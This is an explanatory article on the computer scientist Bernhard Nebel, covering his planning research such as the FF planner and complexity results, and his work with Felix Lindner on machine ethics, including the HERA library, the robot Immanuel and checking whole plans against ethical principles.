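# Bernhard Nebel on machine ethics, autonomous weapons and the prospects of AGI

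## Nebel's career and the planning research behind his work on ethics

Bernhard Nebel is a German computer scientist who held the chair for Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Freiburg from 1996 to 2022. Most of his work is in knowledge representation and automated planning, two branches of artificial intelligence. Knowledge representation studies how to write facts in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. In automated planning, a program computes a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Late in his career, Nebel also published on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they choose or judge actions.

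Nebel's university CV lists more than 200 refereed papers. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes three on ethics that he wrote with Felix Lindner, published in 2017, 2019 and 2020. Two of these apply moral rules to the plans that planning programs return, and they are hard to follow without some idea of what such a program does and why its task is difficult.

### From Hamburg to Freiburg

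Nebel was born in Hamburg in 1956 and studied computer science there, with minors in psychology and linguistics, according to *Neugewählte Mitglieder 2009* (2010), a booklet introducing new members of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. He took his first degree in 1980. He then did civilian service at a Hamburg hospital, held research posts at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Berlin, spent a few months in California in 1985, and spent time at IBM's scientific centre in Stuttgart, according to Academia Europaea's *Bernhard Nebel*.

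Nebel received his doctorate from Saarland University in 1989 for a thesis on the formal foundations of knowledge representation. According to Saarland Informatics Campus, his supervisor was Wolfgang Wahlster, a co-founder of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Nebel worked on knowledge representation at the DFKI until 1993, then became an associate professor at Ulm. Three years later he moved to Freiburg.

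Nebel's honours came mostly for this formal work and its use in robots. The Leopoldina admitted him in 2009, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made him a fellow in 2010. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a fellow at the end of his time in Freiburg, in 2022 according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Nebel*. He also did a good deal of unpaid work for the field. He chaired the programme of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2001 and received that conference's award for distinguished service in 2022.

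In 2019 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), Germany's computer science society, named Nebel one of the ten formative figures in the history of German AI. A jury of 18, headed by the GI's section for artificial intelligence (FBKI), chose from more than 80 living nominees. The list that the Fraunhofer ICT Group published for the ceremony gives his fields as knowledge representation, reasoning and planning.

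His group was probably best known to the wider public for CS Freiburg, a robot football team whose name plays on that of the local club, SC Freiburg. The team competed in the middle-size league of RoboCup, an international competition, with up to four robots a side on a pitch of about nine by five metres. No human could intervene once a game had started. The robots located themselves with laser range finders, looked for the ball with cameras, and chose their next action ten times a second.

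The team won the world title three times, but the sources disagree on when. The Academia Europaea entry lists 1998, 1999 and 2001. Weigel, Gutmann and colleagues (2002), in *CS Freiburg*, give 1998, 2000 and 2001, and add that the team came third in its one other tournament. Their account is more reliable because they built and ran the robots, Nebel was one of them, and they wrote it within a year or so of the last win.

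### What a planning program computes

Suppose a hospital robot has to bring medicine from a storeroom to a ward and then return. A planning program needs a description of the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and the available actions.

A state is a list of the facts that are true. In the starting state, the robot and the medicine are both in the storeroom. The goal is also a list of facts, and it requires the medicine to be in the ward and the robot to be in the storeroom. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete.

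| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Robot in storeroom; medicine in storeroom | Medicine on robot | Medicine in storeroom |
| Go | Robot in storeroom | Robot in ward | Robot in storeroom |
| Unload | Robot in ward; medicine on robot | Medicine in ward | Medicine on robot |
| Return | Robot in ward | Robot in storeroom | Robot in ward |

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the first list into one containing every goal fact. Here the sequence load, go, unload, return is a plan.

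The notation is just as spare. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, a paper that first came out in 2001, write a task as a triple (O, I, G) of actions, initial state and goals. An action o is applicable in a state S if S contains all of its preconditions, and it then produces the new state

(S ∪ add(o)) \ del(o),

that is, the old facts plus the added ones, minus the deleted ones. A sequence P is a plan if G ⊆ Result(I, P): every goal fact is among the facts that hold once the last action is done. The definition asks for nothing else.

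### Why planning is hard

Anyone can find the plan by eye when there are only four actions, but a few hundred allow far too many possible sequences to try them all. Computational complexity theory deals with questions like whether a cleverer method exists. It measures how much time or memory solving a problem takes as its description grows, usually in the worst case.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat this as the rough limit of what is practical. For n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes after 10,000 steps. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years.

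Many problems have no known polynomial algorithm, and complexity theory sorts them into classes. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Co-NP contains those for which a "no" has such a proof. One co-NP question is whether a finished plan of n steps is free of padding, meaning that it fails if any group of steps is removed. Establishing a "yes" may take very long, because there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to consider. A "no" can be proved with a single group, by removing it and running the remaining steps to show that they still reach the goal.

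PSPACE is wider than both. It contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning belongs here partly because plans can be enormously longer than the descriptions of the tasks they solve. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The description for 30 discs fits on a few pages, but the shortest solution has over a billion moves.

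A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for all the others. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even in the simple formalism of the hospital example.

Nebel has spent much of his career on results of this type and has continued this work in retirement. A 2024 paper concerns many agents that must reach their destinations on a network without colliding. A polynomial-time method has existed for almost forty years for networks where agents can travel every link in both directions. Nebel proved that the problem is NP-complete with one-way links, but becomes polynomial again if every point on the network can be reached from every other. A small change in the definition can therefore change how hard the problem is. He and his colleagues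 found a similar effect when they studied how hard it is to check a plan against different ethical principles.

### How FF finds plans anyway

A program can do well on the tasks people actually set despite a worst-case result. FF, short for Fast-Forward, is such a program, and it is probably Nebel's best-known contribution to planning. It searches forward from the initial state, and at each point it estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier task.

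The easier task is the original one with all the delete lists removed, so once a fact becomes true, it stays true. In the hospital example, when the robot goes to the ward, it is then in the ward and also still in the storeroom. It never has to come back, so load, go and unload are enough to reach the goal. This "relaxed" plan has three actions, so FF estimates the distance as three, although the true distance is four.

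The estimate is inaccurate but quick to compute. If facts only accumulate, no action needs to occur twice and no choice can spoil a later one, so the program never has to undo a decision. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that it can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time. Finding the shortest relaxed plan would again be a hard problem, and FF does not attempt it.

An earlier planner, HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, already ignored deletions, but it treated the facts to be achieved as independent of one another. If two goals each need one action of their own and share one preparatory action, HSP counts the preparation twice and estimates four steps. FF extracts a relaxed plan, in which the preparation occurs once, and correctly estimates three.

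FF then uses its estimates in a procedure that its authors call enforced hill-climbing. From the current state it looks for the nearest state with a strictly lower estimate, moves there, and repeats. On the hospital task this goes as follows:

1. At the start the estimate is 3. Going to the ward empty-handed would leave it at 3, while loading the medicine lowers it to 2. FF chooses to load.
2. The only new state within reach is the ward, with the medicine still on the robot. The estimate there is again 2, because the robot must now both unload and return. Nothing has improved, so FF searches one step further and finds that unloading brings the estimate to 1. It adds both actions, go and unload, to the plan.
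3. Returning to the storeroom brings the estimate to 0, and the plan is complete.

In the second step, FF searches outwards, level by level, until it finds a better state, whereas ordinary hill-climbing checks only the immediate neighbours and can get stuck where none of them is better. To save time, FF first tries only the "helpful" actions, which it identifies from the relaxed plan.

FF never removes an action once it has added it to the plan, so it can reach a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Deciding whether a task contains dead ends is itself PSPACE-complete, so FF cannot efficiently check for them in advance. In practice, when enforced hill-climbing fails, it tends to fail quickly. FF then starts again from scratch with a slower search that stops only when it finds a plan or has tried every possibility. The plan FF finds is not guaranteed to be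 the shortest.

At the planning competition of the AIPS conference in 2000, FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners. In explaining this result, Hoffmann and Nebel write that developing the program on standard test problems from the literature biased it towards problems of that sort. Almost none of those problems is particularly hard, since in nearly all of them a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. FF's success therefore shows that many tasks of interest have a simple structure which a good estimate can exploit, but planning is still as hard as before in the worst case.

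### What the goal leaves out

The hospital robot could also have a fifth action, "rush", with the same preconditions and effects as "go", except that the robot pushes through a crowded corridor and the action adds the fact that a visitor is hurt. The sequence load, rush, unload, return is a plan by the definition above, because all the goal facts hold at the end. The visitor's injury is just another fact in the list. Nothing in FF favours either "go" or "rush". Many planners also minimise a quantity such as time, and a planner that minimises time will choose "rush".

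An engineer can partly fix this by adding "visitor unhurt" to the goal. But a goal constrains only the final state, so a plan in which the robot injures the visitor and a nurse then treats the injury would still satisfy it. The goal is also absolute, so the robot would have no plan in an emergency where every option causes some harm. Alternatively, the engineer can assign a large penalty to the harmful action. The planner will then avoid that action unless the alternatives carry larger penalties, which may be good enough for many purposes.

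A numerical penalty for harm does not reflect why the harm occurs. Suppose the visitor gets hurt in one plan because the robot is in a hurry, and in another because the robot knocks him down to clear the way. The injury is the same, so both plans receive the same penalty. Many people would judge the second plan more harshly because it uses the harm as a means to the goal. To distinguish between the two, a program has to examine how the steps of a plan bring about its good and bad results. Nebel took up this problem with Lindner and Robert Mattmüller.

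## HERA and the robot Immanuel: judging single actions by ethical principles

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, is a software library that judges whether an action is permissible under several ethical principles. Its description of a situation includes what causes what, so it can distinguish a robot that hurts a visitor while rushing from one that knocks him down to clear the way.

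Felix Lindner, who worked in Nebel's group at Freiburg, and Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark did most of the work. The formal core comes from a 2016 paper in which Bentzen turned the doctrine of double effect into a logical formula. Under this doctrine, a harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect of a good end, but never as the end or the means. Bentzen took his test case from experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield. According to *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching slides, a robot had to turn stand-ins for people away from danger by moving in front of them, and when two were equally far away it could dither and save neither.

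Nebel's part was smaller. He headed the Freiburg group and co-wrote the main paper on the library, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), which explains how it works. He did not co-write the user studies listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*, which covers papers since 2016. His two later papers on ethics, beginning with Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), deal with whole plans.

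### The causal agency model

HERA needs a formal description of the situation, which its authors call a causal agency model. It has six components, written (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A is the set of actions, including doing nothing.
- C is the set of possible consequences.
- F contains a structural equation for each consequence, which states what makes it true.
- I lists what the agent intends with each action.
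- u assigns a utility, a whole number, to actions and consequences, and also to the absence of a consequence.
- W is the set of options. In each option the agent performs exactly one action.

One of the authors' examples is a care robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr Smith, who refuses to exercise. The robot could tell him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The model has four equations, in which ":=" means "is true exactly when":

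- false belief := lie
- motivated := false belief
- exercises := motivated
- healthy := exercises

If the robot lies, the program sets "lie" to true and works down the list until it reaches "healthy". If the robot refrains, all four consequences are false. The equations may not be circular, so the program can always start with the consequences that depend only on actions and work from there.

The equations also serve to test for causes. HERA uses a "but-for" test: y is a cause of z if both are true in the chosen option and z would have been false but for y. To check this, the program forces y to be false, whatever its own equation requires, and recomputes everything else. In symbols, y causes z in option w of model M if

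M, w ⊨ y ∧ z and M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬z,

where ⊨ means "makes true", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and M{¬y} is the model with y forced to be false. Suppose the robot lies but Mr Smith does not believe it. With "false belief" forced to be false, he stays unmotivated and unhealthy. His false belief is therefore a cause of his health.

Whoever writes the model sets the intentions and utilities, within a few formal restrictions. An agent cannot intend both a fact and its opposite, it always intends the action itself, and the action must have some influence on every consequence the agent intends. In the example, the robot intends to lie and to make Mr Smith healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

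### The principles as formulas

Utilitarianism needs only the utilities. For each option w, the program collects the consequences that hold and the negations of those that do not, and adds up their utilities. Option w is permissible if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′)) for every available option w′,

where cons(w) is that collection. It makes no difference what the agent intends or how the good and bad results come about.

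The doctrine of double effect is more demanding about how an agent brings about its results. An action a is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive utility.
4. No consequence with a negative utility is a but-for cause of one with a positive utility.
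5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences, those of which it is a but-for cause, add up to more than zero.

Condition 5 compares the action with zero rather than with the alternatives. An action that does a little good can therefore pass even when a much better one is available, which utilitarianism would not allow.

The 2017 paper also defines a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The library's do-no-harm and deontological principles are simpler. The first forbids any action that causes a bad consequence, and the second considers only the utility of the action itself.

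In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen added Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The original models do not represent individual people, so Lindner and Bentzen had to add the people an action affects. The Edinburgh slides illustrate the rule with Bob, who gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Alice's happiness is not part of his goal, so he uses her merely as a means, and the rule forbids the gift.

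### The trolley problem, with numbers

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Lindner and colleagues write this as

- one dies := throw
- five die := ¬throw

The utilities are proportional to the number of people: −1 if the one dies and +1 if he lives, −5 if the five die and +5 if they live. By throwing the switch, the bystander intends that the five do not die.

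Throwing the switch has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining has 1 − 5 = −4, so utilitarianism permits throwing it and forbids refraining. Throwing it also passes the double-effect test. The act itself is neutral, the intended consequence is good, and the direct consequences add up to 4. Condition 4 is met because the five still live when the program sets "one dies" to false and keeps the switch thrown, as though the man had jumped clear. His death is therefore a side effect of the rescue and not a cause of it.

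In the footbridge version the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Lindner and colleagues do not model this case, but their lying example has the structure it needs, with a bad consequence leading to the good one:

- one dies := push
- five die := ¬(one dies)

The utilities, their totals and the intention to save the five stay the same. But if the program now sets "one dies" to false, the five die. The man's death is therefore a but-for cause of their survival, so the push violates condition 4. The lie to Mr Smith also violates condition 4, because his false belief is a cause of his health.

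| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility of acting | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Total utility of refraining | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Utilitarian verdict on acting | Permissible | Permissible |
| What happens to the five if "one dies" is forced to be false | They live | They die |
| Double-effect verdict on acting | Permissible | Impermissible (condition 4) |

The paper is less clear about refraining. Its table of verdicts marks the double-effect test as not applicable, because refraining causes nothing in these models, but the text calls refraining permissible. Read literally, condition 3 would forbid anyone to refrain unless they intend something good by it.

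### Immanuel

Lindner and Bentzen built a robot to deliver such verdicts in conversation. Immanuel is a 3D-printed head that can turn, move its eyes and jaw, and speak with a synthetic voice. Its core program takes a causal agency model and a principle, works out the verdict, and records which conditions the action meets or violates. The robot then selects a stored sentence pattern to match. When asked about Mr Smith, it can reply that the doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because lying would use a bad means.

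Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, made the explanations more precise. They use a trolley problem with one person on each track, where the do-no-harm principle permits the bystander to leave the lever alone. A full justification would state, for every consequence, whether it is bad and whether refraining causes it. Their program instead finds the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the verdict, and the facts without which the verdict would change. It can then generate an explanation, for instance that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the first person's death and the second person's survival is not bad, and that the verdict would have been different if refraining had caused the first person's death.

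In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner studied how people respond to such a robot. They showed 80 German-speaking participants a video in which Immanuel describes the footbridge problem and declares that it would push the man. The robot spoke firmly in the version that 45 of them saw. In the version shown to the other 35, it hesitated, said "hm" and "I think", and moved its head and eyes a lot. Most participants disagreed with the robot, as 66 of the 80 would not have pushed the man themselves. Among those who saw the firm robot, 73% judged the action wrong, compared with 77% of those who saw the hesitant one.

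The researchers had expected people to blame the hesitant robot more because it would seem more human. Across all participants, the difference in blame narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). After the researchers excluded the 27 people who already knew about trolley problems, the median blame rating among the remaining 53 was 5 on a five-point scale for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the firm one (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence that hesitation increases blame, because the result came from a pilot study and appeared only after the exclusion. The study shows much more clearly that participants widely rejected the push.

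*Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, by Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, reports a larger online study with more answers to choose from. Each of the 200 participants was assigned one of three dilemmas and shown four videos of Immanuel. The robot gave a utilitarian answer, a deontological one, a fatalistic one that said the choice makes no difference, and a "creative" one that changed the situation. In Mr Smith's case, a creative solution is to remind him how good life is with his grandchildren.

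In that dilemma 57 of 73 participants preferred the creative answer, as did 39 of 64 in a trolley-like case set in a coal mine. In the third dilemma, a child wanted to watch a film that a parent had forbidden; 31 of 63 participants preferred the deontological answer, which was to obey the parent, and 19 preferred the creative one. The preference for creative answers is awkward for a system that can only judge the options in its model, and the researchers also had to write the creative solutions by hand.

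Both studies used recorded videos, but in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), participants talked to Immanuel face to face about whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held and asked for a justification. People who leaned towards utilitarian judgments started out more certain than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Participants in both groups argued for and against lying. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel concluded from work with Immanuel that such a robot could help some people reflect on their own moral views.

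### Models written by hand, and principles that disagree

The main objection to HERA, raised in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that a human has to construct the causal model in advance and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change. This was true of Immanuel too. Möllney (2019) explains in a bachelor's thesis that the robot could reach a decision once it had a model and a principle, but could not yet turn a description of a situation into a model.

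Even a small domain takes considerable work to model. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas) (2024)* describes a double-effect model for a smart home that controls the lights during a fire at night. The model runs on Juno, a later re-implementation of HERA. It had to include even truisms, such as that turning on the lights causes them to be on.

A more serious difficulty is that two reasonable people can write different models of the same case. In the footbridge model above, the man's death saves the five. Someone could reply that his body stops the trolley, and would do so even if he survived. On this view the second equation should be "five die := ¬push". The model then has the same form as the one for the switch, and the push passes the double-effect test. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, where a harm is so close to the means that it is unclear whether it is part of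 the means.

Lindner and colleagues make this choice in another example. An overloaded boat will sink with all four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. In their model, the boat stays afloat because the crew throws him out, not because he dies, and the double-effect test permits the act. They add that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death because he would have drowned anyway, though many people would still say that the crew killed him.

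The utilities matter just as much. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) use the same numbers for the trolley in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, but point out that survival could also have a value of 0, since the people are already alive. This would not affect their own results, which concern the utilitarian and Pareto principles, but it changes the double-effect verdict on the switch. If the survival of the five is worth 0, the bystander no longer intends anything with a positive utility, so throwing the switch fails condition 3. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that verdicts depend on the assigned utilities. In their trolley case, the deontological principle permits pulling the lever, contrary to many textbooks, but forbids it if the modeller assigns a negative utility to pulling.

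Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe the need to engineer models as a limitation and offer a partial remedy. A robot can hold several models at once, each with a probability, and adjust the probabilities as it observes people. In their deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether people consider cakes good or bad, or whether they consider deaths good or bad. Four models cover the possible combinations, each with a probability of 0.25. The robot then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. If people praise good things and condemn bad ones with a probability of 0.8, the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64. Under utilitarianism, the robot's confidence that baking a cake is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while its confidence that killing three people is permissible falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But the robot learns only utilities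 this way. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel leave to future work uncertainty about causes and intentions, which distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case.

They regard disagreement between the principles as useful. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, and when the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask a human. Kuhnert and colleagues found some support for treating conflict as a warning sign. They predicted that people would find dilemmas harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree, as they do about the switch but not the boat, and participants' ratings matched this prediction.

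The authors reply more broadly that HERA makes each verdict explicit and explainable, which is an advantage over a single penalty for harm. Two people who disagree about the footbridge can trace their dispute to one equation, or find that they accept the same model and differ over condition 4. But an explanation is only as good as the model behind it, and HERA has no rule for choosing between principles. Asking a human also takes time, and at the switch, a robot that waits for an answer has in effect refrained from acting, which utilitarianism forbids.

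## How a program can judge whether a whole plan is permissible

HERA judges one action at a time, whereas a planning program returns a sequence. Checking each step separately does not work, because harm can come from the way the steps combine. Suppose a hospital robot parks a cart in front of a fire exit and later locks the only other door. Each step would be harmless alone, but together they leave the ward with no way out. Step-by-step checking can also be too strict. If the robot blocks the exit for a minute to let a bed pass and then clears it, the check would reject the first step even though the second undoes the harm.

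In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) give a utilitarian version of the problem. A program that judged each action alone could never accept a temporary loss, even one that made a much larger gain possible later. They therefore apply ethical principles to the whole plan. They presented a first version at a workshop on explainable planning in 2018, and a journal version followed in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. The University of Rostock's *Vortragsreihe Forschungsethik* (2019), a lecture series on research ethics, lists Nebel as the speaker on this work.

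### A planning task with moral values

The method starts from an ordinary planning task. A fact now gives the value of a variable, such as "lever = left", and actions can have conditional effects. For example, pulling a lever moves it left if it was right, and right if it was left. The modeller also sets the times at which certain events can occur, and these then happen whatever the agent does.

As in HERA, each of the agent's actions and each fact has a utility u, which is negative for bad actions and bad facts. The two sorts of utility are independent, so an action can be bad in itself even if all its effects are good. The value of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. A plan's outcome has the value of its final state, so harm that is gone by the end does not count. To make an injury count even after a nurse has treated it, the modeller has to add a lasting fact, such as "the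 visitor was hurt".

The goal replaces the list of intentions in HERA's causal agency models. The models' description of what causes what is also unnecessary, because the program works this out from the actions' preconditions and effects, which a planner needs anyway.

### The principles, applied to the trolley

The paper tests its definitions on versions of the trolley problems with time steps added. In the switch case, the bystander has one action, "pull", which moves the lever. At time 1 the trolley rolls onto the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The goal is that the five are alive. The outcomes have the same utilities as in HERA's version, so in both the switch and the footbridge case, acting leads to a final state worth 4 and doing nothing leads to one worth −4. The action "push" itself also has a utility of −1.

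Under the deontological principle, a plan is permissible if every action a in it has a utility u(a) ≥ 0. "Pull" has a utility of 0 and passes, while "push" fails.

The utilitarian principle permits a plan with final state sₙ if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′. Both rescues pass because each ends in a state worth 4, while doing nothing ends in one worth −4. Read literally, the definition would also include the starting state, which is worth 6 because all six people are alive, but the paper counts only the states after the trolley has run its course. The comparison also includes states that do not satisfy the goal, so a robot that delivers medicine as instructed acts impermissibly if it could have produced a better state by abandoning the errand.

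To apply the do-no-harm principle, the program checks whether the plan caused each bad fact in the final state. It removes every possible combination of actions from the plan and reruns what is left each time, skipping any action that can no longer take place because an earlier one is missing. The plan is permissible only if every bad fact is still there at the end of every rerun. The one man lives if "pull" is removed, and the man on the bridge lives if "push" is removed, so neither rescue is permissible. Doing nothing is always permissible under this principle because there are no actions to remove.

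In longer plans, it matters which combination of steps the program drops. Suppose boxes block a fire exit at the start, and the robot clears them but later puts them back. The result is no worse than if the robot had done nothing. But if the program drops only the last step, the exit stays clear, so the plan is impermissible. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 do-no-harm rule would have allowed the plan, because the harm already existed at the start.

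The 2019 paper adds a stricter rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or let it happen. A plan fails this Asimovian principle if its final state includes a harm that some other plan, including doing nothing, would have prevented. Every option fails in both trolley problems, because someone dies whom another choice would have saved.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. To tell the two apart, the program keeps the plan's actions but deletes a fact from the effects of some of them. If the plan achieves its goal with that fact but not after the deletion, the fact is a means to the goal. The results match those of HERA's but-for test. In the switch case, the five survive even after the program deletes the man's death, so his death was a side effect. In the footbridge case, they do not survive after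 the deletion, so his death was a means and the plan violates the principle.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) had proposed a simpler test, based only on the order of events. Under this test, one effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and a later action brings about the second. Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2018 workshop paper, in which a robot announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The announcement makes both of them want tea, which is the precondition for serving them. Since Alice gets her tea after Bob, the older test makes Bob's wish for tea a means to Alice's having some. Under the counterfactual test, Bob's wish is a means only to his own tea, because if his wish is deleted, the robot skips him but still serves Alice.

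A fact can also occur more than once in a plan. If the robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room goes dark only when the program deletes "room illuminated" from both actions. Deleting every occurrence does not always work, however. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, but deleting one changes it. The definition therefore covers every combination of deletions.

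The five conditions of the doctrine of double effect in HERA are adapted to plans. Condition 1 becomes the deontological principle, and condition 4 becomes the do-no-instrumental-harm principle. Conditions 2 and 3, which concern what the agent intends, now apply to the goal facts. Condition 5 requires the final state to have a total utility above zero.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
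|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible: utility 0 | Impermissible: utility −1 |
| Utilitarian | Permissible: 4 against −4 | Permissible: 4 against −4 |
| Do no harm | Impermissible: without the pull, the one man lives | Impermissible: without the push, the man lives |
| Asimovian | Impermissible: another option saves him | Impermissible: another option saves him |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible: his death is a side effect | Impermissible: his death is a means |
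| Double effect | Permissible: all five conditions hold | Impermissible: conditions 1 and 4 fail |

The push fails several principles for different reasons. Nebel and his co-authors suggested that a planner could use such reasons to explain why it prefers one plan to another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), by researchers at King's College London, takes up the idea. For a plan that involves a lie, their program identifies "lying is bad" as the fact that is necessary and sufficient for the verdict. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) adapts three of the definitions so that people can work out which principle a robot follows.

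### Why some checks are cheap and others are not

The deontological check needs a single pass through the plan, so it takes polynomial time. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the other principles is much harder in the worst case.

Checking a plan against do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. As with checking a plan for padding, one shortened version is enough for the program to answer "no", but it may have to rule out every shortened version before it can answer "yes". The hardness proof for the do-no-harm check uses 3SAT, a standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each variable becomes a step in a plan, and keeping the step stands for "true" while dropping it stands for "false". The harm is avoidable only if some choice satisfies every condition, so a fast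 harm check would also solve 3SAT fast.

The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. The utilitarian proof is short:

1. Take any planning task and set all its utilities to zero.
2. Add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which are false at the start and worth 1 each.
3. Add one action that can make g₁ true at any time, and another that makes g₂ true but requires the original goal to hold first.
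4. Make g₁ the new goal, and ask whether the one-step plan that achieves it is permissible.

The one-step plan ends in a state worth 1. The agent can reach a state worth 2 only if the original task has a solution. The one-step plan is therefore permissible exactly when the original task has no solution, so a fast utilitarian checker could be used to determine quickly whether any planning task is solvable.

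Double effect avoids this cost because its fifth condition does not compare the plan with the alternatives.

### Finding a permissible plan

All these results concern a plan that already exists. A robot also has to find a permissible one, and if it generates plans and then checks each of them, it may have to reject a great many. In *Moral Planning* (2018), a master's project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised at Freiburg, Milan Benninger tried to build the do-no-harm principle into the search.

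Benninger modified A*, a standard search method that always continues from the state n with the lowest value of g(n) + h(n), where g is the cost so far and h the estimated cost to the goal. His version adds a moral penalty:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · g_moral(n) + h(n)

To calculate g_moral, the program runs the shortened versions of the plan so far and counts how many of the current bad facts each one would have avoided. The highest count is the penalty, and ω sets its weight. The program keeps penalised states in the search because a later action may still undo the harm. Before returning a plan, it applies the full do-no-harm check.

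Benninger also tried variants that need less computation. One counts all the bad facts in a state, whoever caused them. Another uses no penalty and checks only the plans that reach the goal. He tested them on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. He added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track. The times below are in seconds. The tests used FF's heuristic as the estimate h and had a time limit of one hour.

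| Puzzle | Steps: ordinary A* / permissible plan | Ordinary A* | Full penalty | Count of bad facts | Check at goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.006 | 0.429 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 7 / 9 | 0.001 | 0.767 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 0.213 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 775 | 809 |

In the third puzzle, the ordinary planner takes a short cut that kills the cat, and the permissible plan is more than four times as long. The fourth puzzle adds a train crash that the player cannot prevent, and even the variants that need the least computation now take more than a thousand times as long to run. The program can skip the check when a state contains no bad facts, but the crash puts a bad fact into almost every state. The program must therefore confirm that no selection of steps from the plan would have prevented the crash. A 22-step plan has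 4,194,304 possible selections, and each further step doubles that number.

FF's estimate helped little. It doesn't account for the cat, so it keeps steering the search towards plans that kill the cat. In the third puzzle, checking only at the goal took 0.629 seconds with FF's estimate and 0.216 seconds with almost no estimate.

Four small puzzles provide little evidence about typical tasks. But a hospital has many harms that a robot cannot prevent, so the fourth puzzle may be closer to ordinary conditions than the other three. Benninger suggests forbidding even temporary harm, which would let the program discard a bad state immediately, but the robot could then no longer block the fire exit even for a minute.

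### When the test blames the wrong thing

One of Benninger's smaller examples exposes a problem with the do-no-harm definition. A crate stands on the railway track from the start, and the player walks past it to push a different crate onto the goal. The train then crashes into the first crate, as it would have if the player had stayed still. But if the program drops the player's first move, the rest of the route shifts by one square, and the player happens to push the first crate off the track. Under the definition, the plan has therefore caused an avoidable crash. Most people would say the player failed to prevent the crash, and the do-no-harm principle is supposed to distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

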